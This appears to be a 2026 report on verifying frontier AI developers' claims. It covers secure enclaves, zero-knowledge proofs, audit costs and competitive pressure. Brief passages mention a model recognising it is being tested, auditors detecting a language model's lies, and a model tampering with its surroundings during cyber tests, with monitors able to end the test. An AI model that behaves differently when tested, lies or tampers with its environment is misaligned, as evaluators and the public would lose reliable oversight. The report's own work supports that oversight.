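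Evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a developer that sees their test questions could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. The score would then measure memory more than ability. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models.

In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) say that a mutual privacy problem exists when each side needs something the other wants to hide. They recall that Volkswagen's cars could detect an official emissions test, partly from the steering wheel's position, and reduced their emission controls at other times. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout, so it would not need such a detector.

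Four methods offer some protection: supervised work on site, restricted remote access, secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs.

### Supervised work on site

The evaluator signs a confidentiality agreement and works at the developer's office, on its computers, while staff or software monitor the work. Before the results leave the building, the developer checks them for secrets.

Testing a model on the developer's own computers keeps the weights on the premises, but the evaluator sees whatever the work requires and the developer can see every test question. The developer has to trust the evaluator to be discreet, while the evaluator has to trust the developer to hand over complete records and load the right model, since the evaluator can't tell which model is answering.

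The model runs at its normal speed, so the overhead is staff time, as in METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic.

### Restricted remote access

Most evaluators already query models remotely, through an interface to the developer's servers. This keeps the weights hidden from the evaluator, but the developer can read the questions because they arrive in plain text. Some developers promise certain customers that they will keep no data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. Because of the risk of leaks, the makers of the reasoning test ARC-AGI tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and withheld their fully private set.

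A more elaborate form lets outsiders study data that they never see. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe a 2023 trial at the French video platform Dailymotion, which used software from the nonprofit OpenMined:

1. Dailymotion put data about its video recommendations on a secure server and gave researchers mock data to practise on.
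2. The researchers wrote a program and submitted it with an explanation of what they wanted to find out.
3. Dailymotion reviewed the program and let it run on the real data.
4. The researchers received only the answer, which was that the platform did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

An AI developer could do the same with its training data or its logs of internal AI use. An evaluator who never reads the records has much less to pass to a rival. However, the company sees every question, can refuse any of them, and supplies the data. If it left an embarrassing month out of its logs, the program's answer would be correct only for the other months.

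Beers and Toner don't say how much computing overhead the trial added. It should be small, since the program runs normally once the company approves it. Reviewing the code takes time, but the trial avoided the long legal review that access to the data would have required.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer burns a secret into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign messages. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's published certificates. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory.

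The chip also computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each layer of software as it loads. Changing one character of a file changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct model weights from their hash or find a different file with the same hash. The chip signs a report of the software's hashes, called an attestation. Before sending any secrets, the developer and the evaluator each check that the attestation matches the software they agreed on.

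This works only if that software doesn't leak data. The developer may want to hide its code for running the model, but the evaluator doesn't want to send questions to a program it can't read. Even a secret program consists of ordinary steps, such as adding and multiplying tables of numbers. In Trask and colleagues' solution, the enclave lets hidden code call only steps from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

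The first trial with an AI developer took place in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes how OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AISI ran five biology questions through GPT-2, an old public model. The session took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the computation. Neither the model nor the questions were secret, and the evaluator could see the model's architecture.

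On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot that protected real secrets belonging to both the developer and the evaluators (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unreleased questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the questions or the model's responses, and the evaluators could not see the weights.

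The protection was weaker than the general design allows. AVERI accepted some proprietary Google code that outsiders could not inspect, because replacing all of it would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system to check it against its published hash. Google's services signed and verified the attestation, and the enclave ran in Google's cloud. A cloud host would normally have to collude with the chip maker to cheat. Because Google also owned the model, the evaluators had to trust it more than they would have had to trust a neutral host.

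Trask and colleagues say the computing overhead is below 5%, but that figure comes from the chip maker Nvidia, and they publish no timings of their own. They think the main obstacle is now the human work of legal agreements and code review.

Enclaves could also allow deeper tests. Tinfoil (2026), which sells enclave hosting, describes a design by the think tank Pour Demain in which an evaluator records and alters a model's internal activity while the weights stay sealed in the enclave. The design would reduce the risk of theft that Hurel and colleagues see in letting evaluators read a model's internals.

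Developers also have commercial reasons to improve enclaves. Anthropic has published a design for running its models in them. Irregular, which worked on the design, explains that enclaves can hide a customer's data and a company's weights from the cloud provider that hosts both.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses at least 95% of requests for help with cyberattacks. An evaluator has 1,000 secret requests to test this. They could use a procedure like the one that Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose in *Attestable Audits*:

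1. The developer computes a hash of the model's weights and publishes it in a public log, which fixes the model without revealing it.
2. The evaluator publishes hashes of the 1,000 requests and of the program that will mark the answers.
3. An enclave starts and produces an attestation of its software, along with a new public key. Both sides check the attestation.
4. The developer encrypts the model with the enclave's key and sends it in. The evaluator does the same with the requests and the marking program.
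5. The enclave decrypts the files, checks all three hashes and runs the test. The model refuses 970 requests.
6. The enclave signs a statement that links the three hashes to the score of 97%, publishes it, and deletes everything else.

If the developer had submitted a more cautious model, its hash would not have matched the log. The evaluator could not have swapped in harder requests after publishing the hash of the original ones. The developer never sees the requests, so it can't train on them, and the evaluator can reuse them on the next model.

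The attestation does not prove that customers get the model that was tested. The developer could test one version and sell another that is more helpful and less cautious. Even with identical weights, the product might have different hidden instructions, filters or tools. An honest developer has the same problem when it fixes a small fault or compresses the model to save money, because either change produces a new hash.

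Schnabl and colleagues' remedy is to serve customers from enclaves too, so that each answer comes with an attestation linking it to the audited model and its score. The hash would need to cover the instructions and filters as well as the weights, and a company would have to run its whole service in enclaves.

Spot checks would be cheaper than proving every answer. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) proposes letting anyone who doubts an answer demand proof that the evaluated model produced it. If a company used a different model for 1% of answers, 300 random challenges would have about a 95% chance of catching it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This requires that the company not know in advance which answers outsiders will challenge. The company also has an incentive to prove as few answers as possible.

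The attestation also does not show that the test was any good. The 1,000 requests may be too easy, the marking program may count a vague answer as a refusal, or the model may have recognised that it was being tested. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) likewise says that attestation can establish which model and marking rules produced a result, but not whether the result is fair or correct.

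### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can replace the trusted chip with mathematics. The developer's computer runs the model and produces a proof that the result is correct. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, designed one for language models:

1. The evaluator chooses what to measure, such as how likely the model is to give a particular set of refusals.
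2. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, which fixes them as a hash would.
3. The evaluator then reveals the test texts. The developer can no longer adapt the model to them.
4. The developer runs the model on the texts and produces the score and a proof.
5. The evaluator checks the proof, which takes less than half a second.

A short proof can cover billions of calculations because the developer encodes each table of numbers as a polynomial. The arithmetic uses a finite set of p numbers, where p has 77 digits. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree on at most d/p of all points, so checking one random point will almost certainly expose a false entry. The protocol starts from the score and works backward, reducing a claim about each layer's output to a claim about its input, until it reaches the weights and the test texts, which are already fixed.

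The proof hides the weights and the intermediate values, but the evaluator must know the architecture. The developer sees the test texts, so the evaluator needs new ones for every audit. Both sides must still trust that the proof software is correct and that the committed weights belong to the model they care about. The proof applies to a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole-number form, which may behave slightly differently from the original.

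Speed is the biggest problem. Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights reading a text of 512 tokens. They got this figure by adding up the times of separate operations, measured on artificial data, and have not yet run a complete proof. Without a proof, reading the text takes about 13 trillion calculations, which the chip they used can do in roughly a tenth of a second, so the proof takes more than 1,000 times as long.

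That proving time might be acceptable for a short test, since a thousand texts would take about 36 hours on one chip and a developer could use many chips at once. But AISI's cyber tests allow a model at least 10 million tokens. Even if proving time rose only in proportion to the text's length, proving one such run for the 13-billion-weight model would take a month on one chip. The actual time would be longer, because some of the work grows with the square of the length.

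Researchers have found ways to speed up proofs, but these methods have drawbacks. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately so that many machines can share the work, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that generates proofs in milliseconds, but each proof contains some of the model's weights.

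Proofs about training are much further from practical use. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for proving that a hidden model was trained on a hidden dataset, then answering questions about both. A check for copyrighted images cost $108, and a more thorough audit of a small recommendation system cost $8,456. But the image models had only a few million weights, and proving one training step on one image took up to 328 seconds. The method would also accept a deliberately poisoned dataset.

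Until such proofs become practical, an evaluator who needs to know what training rewarded still has to read the code.

| Test | Method | Model | Time or speed | Slowdown against normal running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, Anthropic and AISI, 2024 | Enclave with a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs AI models | GPT-2 | 71 seconds for five questions, including file transfers | Below 5%, by Nvidia's figure |
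| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | Enclave without a GPU | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights, compressed | 1.84 tokens a second | About 110 times, against 202 tokens a second on a GPU |
| Trask and colleagues, 2026 | Enclave with a GPU | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size not public | Not published | Below 5%, by Nvidia's figure |
| zkLLM, as measured in *Towards Verifiable AI* | Zero-knowledge proof | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one run of the model | Probably hundreds of times or more |
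| Liang and colleagues, 2026 | Zero-knowledge proof | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for 512 tokens | More than 1,000 times |

The second row makes enclaves look slower than they are. On the same number of ordinary processor cores, Schnabl and colleagues' model ran at 2.04 tokens a second without an enclave, so the enclave slowed it by only about 10%. The lack of a GPU explains almost all the rest of the slowdown. They expected a suitable GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

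### Weaknesses in the hardware

Developers can object that an enclave is one more thing for an attacker to break. Researchers have broken enclaves by inferring secrets from side effects such as timing, disturbing chips to cause errors they could exploit, and tricking processors into confusing one area of memory with another. If a chip's signing key leaks, anyone who has it can forge attestations.

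Manufacturers fix many of these flaws, and a user can refuse any chip that runs outdated built-in software. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same test on chips from different manufacturers, so that a forger would have to break them all. Using several chips makes the score more trustworthy, but it also puts the secrets at greater risk, because breaking any one enclave is enough to leak the model.

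The damage from a broken enclave also depends on where the machine is. If it is in the developer's own data centre, the weights stay there, and a breach mainly threatens the secrecy of the evaluator's questions and the reliability of the score. If the evaluator or an outside host runs it, a breach could expose the weights. A developer worried about theft can therefore offer to host the enclave, but that gives a dishonest developer physical access to the machine meant to check its claims.

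Secrecy can make some tests more dangerous because a developer cannot watch a model inside an enclave that hides the evaluator's work. Live monitoring could have caught some of the cyber incidents of summer 2026 sooner. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tampered with its surroundings, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop. But Bicakci describes the standard measurement as covering the software's initial state, so an enclave would need extra checks to detect later changes. For cyber tests, both sides should agree on a monitor that runs inside the enclave and can end the test.

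Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI, has raised a different objection. In August 2025, after American politicians proposed that exported chips should be able to report their location, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a built-in way to disable or secretly control a chip would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments would eventually find. His main example was the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found serious weaknesses.

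Nvidia has a commercial interest in objecting, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government can track or switch off. But its security argument against a remote off switch is sound. The argument is weak against the attestation in the worked example, which reports on software when the user asks and gives nobody the power to stop the chip. Nvidia itself sells this function, and both GPU enclave pilots used its H100 chip. Reber also distinguished hardware backdoors from optional software that the owner controls.

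The objection matters more for proposals to enforce rules through hardware. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, has worked with the startup Mithril Security to demonstrate how secure hardware could enforce AI policies. If a chip needs an outsider's permission to run, anyone who steals the power to grant that permission can shut the chip down. Evaluators who only want to know how a company used its computing can avoid this danger by asking for signed usage records instead.

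### What works on the largest models

On-site work and restricted remote access already work for models of any size, though both require a good deal of trust. Enclaves are ready for question-and-answer tests on models that fit on one chip. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would need at least 13 chips like the one in the Gemini pilot, and Trask and colleagues leave connecting them securely to future work. According to the 2024 pilot's report, the timing of messages between chips could reveal details of the model. Zero-knowledge proofs remain too slow for routine tests of the largest models.

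Beers and Toner wrote in February 2025 that developers could no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for refusing access. That claim was premature, because the only enclave test of a language model they could cite used public questions and GPT-2. Since the Gemini pilot, it has been a fair criticism of a developer that refuses all confidential benchmark tests, but it is still too strong when applied to long tests with tools or inspections of how a company trained its model.

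All four methods also depend on someone choosing what to examine. An enclave can show that a particular model got a particular score, but it can't rule out that the company has a more dangerous one. A proof about a set of logs can be valid even if staff left the relevant incident out of them.

Technology helps even less with claims about decisions and culture. A company may say that it takes warnings from its safety staff seriously, or that commercial pressure did not affect a release. It could publish a hash of its decision records every day, and an evaluator could later confirm that nobody had rewritten them. But the records might omit what a manager said in the corridor, or why an engineer didn't raise a concern. To find that out, an evaluator has to interview the people involved privately, with some protection for those who speak openly.

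## What verification costs in money, staff and computing

The expenses of outside verification are evaluators' fees, the developer's staff time, computing, and setting up secure access. Private interviews, for example, take staff away from other work, and someone has to pay the interviewer.

### What makes up the bill

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) consider reviews that check whether a company follows its safety framework, the document that sets out how it will manage severe risks. They expect longer reviews to cost more in fees, and a review takes longer if the relevant information is scattered across teams. Reviews also take staff time, because senior managers have to negotiate the terms, employees give interviews, and lawyers may need to oversee which documents the reviewers see. Some of these costs are the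 same for a narrow review as for a broad one.

The entries below are rough judgements about what drives each cost.

| Cost | Effect of a larger model | Effect of more releases | Fixed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' fees | Small | Large, unless one review covers several releases | Learning how the company works |
| Developer's staff time | Small | Large | Negotiating terms, legal preparation |
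| Computing | Large | Large | Almost none |
| Secure access | Moderate, since a larger model needs more protected chips | Small once the system exists | Most of it |

Computing costs depend heavily on how many tokens the evaluator lets the model use. AISI's cyber tests allowed between 10 million and 100 million tokens per attempt. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) quotes Anthropic's price for Claude Opus 4.7 as $5 per million input tokens. At that price, 1,000 attempts would cost $50,000 with the smaller budget and $500,000 with the larger one. The true figure could be higher, because output costs five times as much as input, or lower, because stored text that the model rereads costs a tenth as much. A developer that supplies its own model pays only what it costs to run, which is presumably less than the list price.

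### Published estimates

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated, "with very high uncertainty", the cost of an audit at each of their assurance levels. An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit several million dollars a year. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate models, so they have an interest in verification looking affordable.

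METR's assessment at Anthropic offers a rough check. It took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or about half a person-year. If a person-year costs $500,000 including overheads, METR spent roughly $265,000 on labour. The assessment covered one question about one company, so a broader audit at AAL-2 could plausibly cost $1 million.

Estimates for AI laws vary much more, partly because they measure different things. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the EU AI Act, which drew on a study the Commission paid for, put the cost of verification at €3,000 to €7,500 per high-risk system, on top of €6,000 to €7,000 for meeting the law's requirements. Also in 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, estimated that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five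 years. The Commission had a reason to emphasise the small cost per system because it was proposing the law, and the Center, as a critic of the law, had a reason to emphasise the total.

Neither figure is a good guide to the cost of frontier audits. The Commission assumed an average system worth about €170,000, and even the cheapest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe would cost dozens of times the Commission's figure for verification.

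### A worked example

Suppose a developer releases two models a year and hires an evaluator to audit each at AAL-1 for $450,000, the middle of the fee range. Assume each audit also takes $50,000 of computing and half a person-year of the developer's staff time, worth $200,000. Secure access costs another $300,000 a year, regardless of the number of releases. The total would be $1.7 million a year, or $4.5 million with six releases.

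| Developer's annual revenue | Two releases a year | Six releases a year |
|---|---|---|
| $68 billion | 0.0025% of revenue | 0.007% |
| $200 million | 0.85% | 2.3% |
| $10 million | 17% | 45% |

The first row shows Anthropic's annualized revenue, based on the $17 billion it took in during the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's report of a securities filing. Cost is a poor reason for a company of that size to refuse an AAL-1 audit, even if every assumption here is too low by a factor of ten. The smallest company might not release a model at all if it had to pay for the same audits.

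### Paying with access or with effort

The cost also depends on what the developer lets the evaluator see, because an evaluator with less access may be able to compensate with more testing. Goyal and colleagues measured this tradeoff in experiments where small neural networks acted as auditors.

The researchers ran each combination of access, data (queries or recorded answers) and auditor size 64 times, then looked for combinations that gave equally good audits. "Compute" in the paper's title means the size of the auditor. Even the largest auditor had only about 200,000 adjustable numbers, so the results don't directly show what an audit would cost in dollars.

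For the first task in the table, quality means a small error in the estimate. For the other two, it is the chance that the auditor rates a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Models audited | Gain from more data | Gain from a larger auditor | Gain from deeper access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
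| Estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, given a fairly large auditor | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detect a response that belongs to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Useful up to about 100 queries per model | Little | 0.08 from the raw score, 0.06 from the last hidden layer, 0.05 from the first |
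| Detect a language model's lies | Four models with 24 to 72 billion weights | 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | At most 0.035 | 0.13 from the hidden layer nearest the output, 0.01 or less from each further one |

In the first task, a developer's refusal to give deeper access barely hinders the evaluator, because the predictions already contain the answer and the evaluator mainly needs enough of them. In the second task, an auditor that saw only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.50 whatever its size, and no number of queries helped.

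Lie detection falls in between. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to the hidden layers, the auditor scored 0.90 on average. With 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, it scored 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and the layer, it scored 0.98. A developer that withheld that layer would therefore make the auditor collect 30 times as many transcripts for a slightly worse result. Mistral's model was the only one on which extra data could make up for the missing layers.

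But these auditors had learned from lies that the models told when instructed to, and they did much worse on other kinds. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind of lie it fell to about chance for two of the models. Evaluators of a frontier model would not know in advance what kind of lie to expect. The experiments support Goyal and colleagues' recommendation to negotiate over access, data and computing together, but they don't provide prices that a contract could use.

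### Small developers and scarce evaluators

The cost objection is most persuasive from developers much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. Homewood and colleagues accept that reviews may be too expensive for companies with small budgets and few managers. Brundage and colleagues concede that some startups might abandon a product if they could not manage even a basic audit. Requiring every developer to pass the same audit would protect the largest companies from competition, since those companies can spread the fixed costs over far more revenue.

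Audits are even harder for academic projects to afford, because they may have no revenue. A research group with a $500,000 grant could spend the whole sum on one AAL-1 audit. Groups that publish their models' weights also cannot charge every user for access to recover the cost. However, open-weight projects save on secure access, because anyone can download the model and run white-box tests without an enclave or a protected room, and the developer has no secret weights to protect. Evaluators would still need the developer's help to check claims about training data or how it decided to release the model.

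More money would not quickly fix the shortage of evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimated that probably only a few hundred people worldwide specialise full-time in evaluating frontier AI safety. They estimated that METR had about 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while AISI reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. They thought evaluators could probably provide broad coverage at the lower assurance levels by drawing on related professions, but could not immediately meet demand if every frontier developer wanted the highest levels.

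Developers are short of staff for this work too, because only the engineers who train the models can answer many of an evaluator's questions. A company of 20 people that assigns one of them to an audit gives up 5% of its workforce. Training new evaluators is slow because much of the relevant experience exists only inside the companies.

The shortage of qualified assessors can also give developers an excuse to avoid audits. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to undergo independent external evaluation, but only to the extent that they can find qualified assessors, so a developer that did not want an audit would have little reason to search hard.

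### Thresholds, shared funding and reuse

A size threshold addresses much of the objection made on behalf of small companies. Even AAL-1, the minimum that Brundage and colleagues recommend, is meant only for developers whose systems are within a year of the most capable. Most startups that build products on someone else's model would be exempt.

It is hard to set a threshold for which companies need outside verification. Regulators can measure revenue, spending or training compute more easily than capability, but a small company may build a dangerous model cheaply, for example by distilling a larger one or by training on biological data alone. Brundage and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable regulators could quickly exempt companies covered by mistake. Regulators would also need a way to identify dangerous small developers below the threshold.

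Shared funding would help with the companies that remain. An industry-wide levy proportional to each company's revenue could pay for audits, so that a small developer with a risky model would not bear the whole cost. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's revenue alone would raise $68 million a year, enough for 68 audits at the lowest estimate for AAL-2. Insurers, government-run funds or business customers could also pay. Brundage and colleagues favour more research into these options and do not recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

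The third way to save is to use one audit for several purposes. A customer, an insurer and a government buyer may all want to know whether a company controls access to its weights, and one confidential report could serve all three. Companies already do this in information security. Anthropic, for example, holds an ISO 27001 certificate that it can show to any customer. Frontier AI auditing still lacks agreed criteria of that kind, so each party might ask for a different test.

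Evaluators also don't have to repeat the whole audit for each release. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so Brundage and colleagues suggest examining them once or twice a year. Evaluators would review each new model at release and use automated monitoring for things that change daily. In the worked example, if the second release needed only a quarter of a full audit, the annual bill would fall from $1.7 million to about $1.2 million.

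Homewood and colleagues also suggest some cheaper measures inside the company, such as appointing one person to deal with the reviewers, consulting lawyers early, and fixing obvious problems in an internal review first. But an internal review may lead staff to prepare good documents instead of changing what they do.

### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

Anthropic announced the largest known spending plan for embedded evaluation on 18 September 2026. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards.

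The money is for "building capacity in this area", which could include hiring, training and tools as well as evaluations of Anthropic's own models. A Reuters report, *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), describes the companies as "committing" the money, which is stronger wording than Anthropic's own statement.

If Anthropic spent its whole share on evaluation, it would spend $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The sum is larger relative to the company's losses, since $50 million a quarter is about 9% of its $567 million operating loss that quarter. It would also pay for 40 audits a year at $5 million each, a reasonable reading of "several million" for the two highest assurance levels. Frontier evaluation may cost far more than Brundage and colleagues expected, but it seems likelier that most of the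 money will go toward building a business that can also serve other customers.

Accenture has other reasons to invest. Its shares rose 7% in extended trading after the announcement. In December 2025 Anthropic and Accenture had announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Stanciuc notes that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

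In 2025, Homewood and colleagues listed Accenture among consulting firms with low expertise in frontier AI and little or no experience of compliance reviews. Accenture's purchase of Faculty, agreed in January 2026, partly addresses the lack of expertise. Faculty had about 400 staff at the time, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). If half of them moved to evaluation, they would be a large addition to a field of a few hundred people.

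### Who pays the evaluator

According to Stanciuc, when Anthropic announced that it would pay Accenture directly, it acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither yet exists.

An evaluator who wants another contract from the developer has a reason to go easy on it, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Developers can also shop for lenient evaluators, which takes business from honest ones. For AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues therefore require that someone other than the audited company pay for the audit. They note that other professions consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees.

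Accenture as a whole would easily pass that test, because $200 million from Anthropic would be about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion annual revenue. But the same sum would be $500,000 for each of the 400 staff at Faculty, the unit that does the work, so Faculty could depend heavily on one client. A fee test also leaves out Accenture's sales of services built around Claude, which an alarming report about the model could hurt.

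Accenture also has a reputation to protect, and clients might stop trusting its other work if they found that it had hidden a serious problem. Homewood and colleagues mention that concern for reputation can restrain auditors generally. This restraint is weaker if outsiders rarely learn that an audit was poor, which may be the case when much of the evidence is confidential. An evaluator that takes no fee avoids the financial conflict of interest but can still be under pressure to please companies. METR has acknowledged that its need for good relations with them can affect its drafting.

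If a levy or a government fund paid for evaluations, an evaluator's next payment would no longer depend on what it reported about the developer, provided that the fund also chose the evaluator. Evaluators would still compete to please a developer that chose them.

### When a cheap audit is worth little

The easiest way to answer the cost objection is to make the audit smaller. Homewood and colleagues describe a minimalist version in which a large accounting firm reads documents such as policies and organisation charts, the company announces that a review took place, and the findings delay nothing. Such a review can establish that a company has written rules for releasing models, but not that anyone followed them.

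Suppose one release in ten has a serious safety flaw and audits raise no false alarms. If a careful audit finds 70% of such flaws, a pass reduces the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 3%. If a cheap audit finds only 10% of them, a pass reduces the chance to about 9%. Customers who treat the two passes alike would be safer without the cheap audit, because they might then take their own precautions.

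Software can do some useful checks cheaply. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* used an AI agent to look for faults in benchmarks, the tests used to measure models. Based on ten audits on each of six benchmarks, it estimates an average cost of about $0.60 per task, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks. The method inspects tests, not companies, but evaluators might automate similar work on logs and release records and spend the savings on interviews. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to lower costs over time, but say rising stakes may justify spending more on computing for audits, which could cancel the saving.

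## Delay and the fear of falling behind competitors

Delaying a model for a $450,000 audit can cost a developer far more than the audit's fees. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $185 million a day. If a new model would raise that revenue by 10%, a two-week delay would cost roughly $260 million, about 150 times the annual audit bill of $1.7 million in the earlier example. Some of that revenue would arrive later, but some would go to a competitor whose model was ready.

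Developers argue that outside checks take time and that rivals in the United States or China will not wait. They also argue that a lead of even a few weeks is very valuable, because customers move to the best model and a better model helps its developer build the next one. Many people inside the companies agree that rivals will not wait. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier developers wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They were writing about the speed of AI research, which outside checks slow only in some cases.

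### What has to wait

If a finished model waits two weeks for an evaluator before release, the company's researchers can use it in the meantime and start work on its successor. Every model, including the sixth, then reaches customers two weeks late. If development itself stops for two weeks per model, the delays add up, and the sixth model is twelve weeks late.

Many outside checks don't delay developers. METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic ran alongside the company's research. However much staff time it took, there is no sign that it slowed Anthropic much.

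The delay objection therefore applies mainly to checks that a developer must pass before it may continue. When checks run alongside the work, the evaluator may find a serious flaw after customers have the model. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights it has published. A sensible compromise is to do most of the checking early, on unfinished versions and company procedures, and to keep a short final check that can stop a release.

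### How long evaluators have had

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time from months to days. According to The Decoder's summary of the story, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 went through six months of tests, while some testers had only days to test o3. People involved said the work had become less thorough and OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. They also complained that OpenAI tested intermediate versions of its models instead of the final ones.

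OpenAI defended the shorter schedule by saying that automation had made testing more efficient and that the intermediate versions were nearly identical to the final models. Automation helps with tests that someone has already designed, but it helps less with finding dangers that nobody thought to test for. Windows Central noted that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

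Some evaluators had weeks rather than days. METR had about three weeks with early versions of o3 and o4-mini, which it called a relatively short time, and about four weeks with GPT-5 later that year.

| Work | Time | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| All testing of GPT-4, 2022–23 | Six months | Before release |
| Some testers of o3, 2025 | Days | Before release |
| METR on o3 and o4-mini, 2025 | About three weeks | Before release |
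| METR on GPT-5, 2025 | About four weeks | Before release |
| Inquiry into OpenAI's agents, August 2026 | Six days on site | After the incident |
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Eleven weeks | Alongside research |

These periods are not strictly comparable, since the GPT-4 figure includes OpenAI's own testing. Still, no release had to wait for the longest outside assessment in the table, which fits the idea that developers object more to delay than to scrutiny.

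The number of weeks is also a poor measure of how much an evaluator can do. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that giving auditors a million documents is no better than giving them nothing, because they mainly need access to people. Developers could help speed up audits by making their engineers available.

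### Why each company declines alone

A simple game shows how two companies can both want outside checks and still refuse them. Each chooses whether to let an outsider check its model before release. If both allow it, they stay level and serious accidents are less likely, so each gets a payoff of 3. If neither does, they stay level but run more risk, and each gets 2. If only one does, it falls behind and gets 1, while the other moves ahead and gets 4.

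| | Company B checks | Company B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Company A checks | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Company A does not | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B checks, A gets 3 by checking and 4 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 1 by checking and 2 by skipping. A therefore gets 1 more by skipping, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both skip and get 2, although each would get 3 if both checked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

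A rule that binds both companies leaves only two possible outcomes, 3 each with checks or 2 each without, so both should vote for checks. The rule needs a penalty to hold. Any fine worth more than 1 is enough, because a company that skipped checks would then get less than 3 if its rival checked and less than 1 if its rival also skipped.

The companies might also keep checking without a law, because they release models repeatedly. Suppose each checks until the other skips a check, after which neither checks again. A company that skips gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round. Skipping therefore brings no overall gain if the company values each round at least half as much as the one before. A company that expects the race to end soon, with one winner, will not value later rounds that much.

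Either solution requires each company to know what the other did. In his September essay, Amodei described embedded evaluators as the key step in making it possible to verify commitments to slow down. So outside verification may cause some of the delay companies fear, but without it they would find it hard to agree that everyone should accept that delay.

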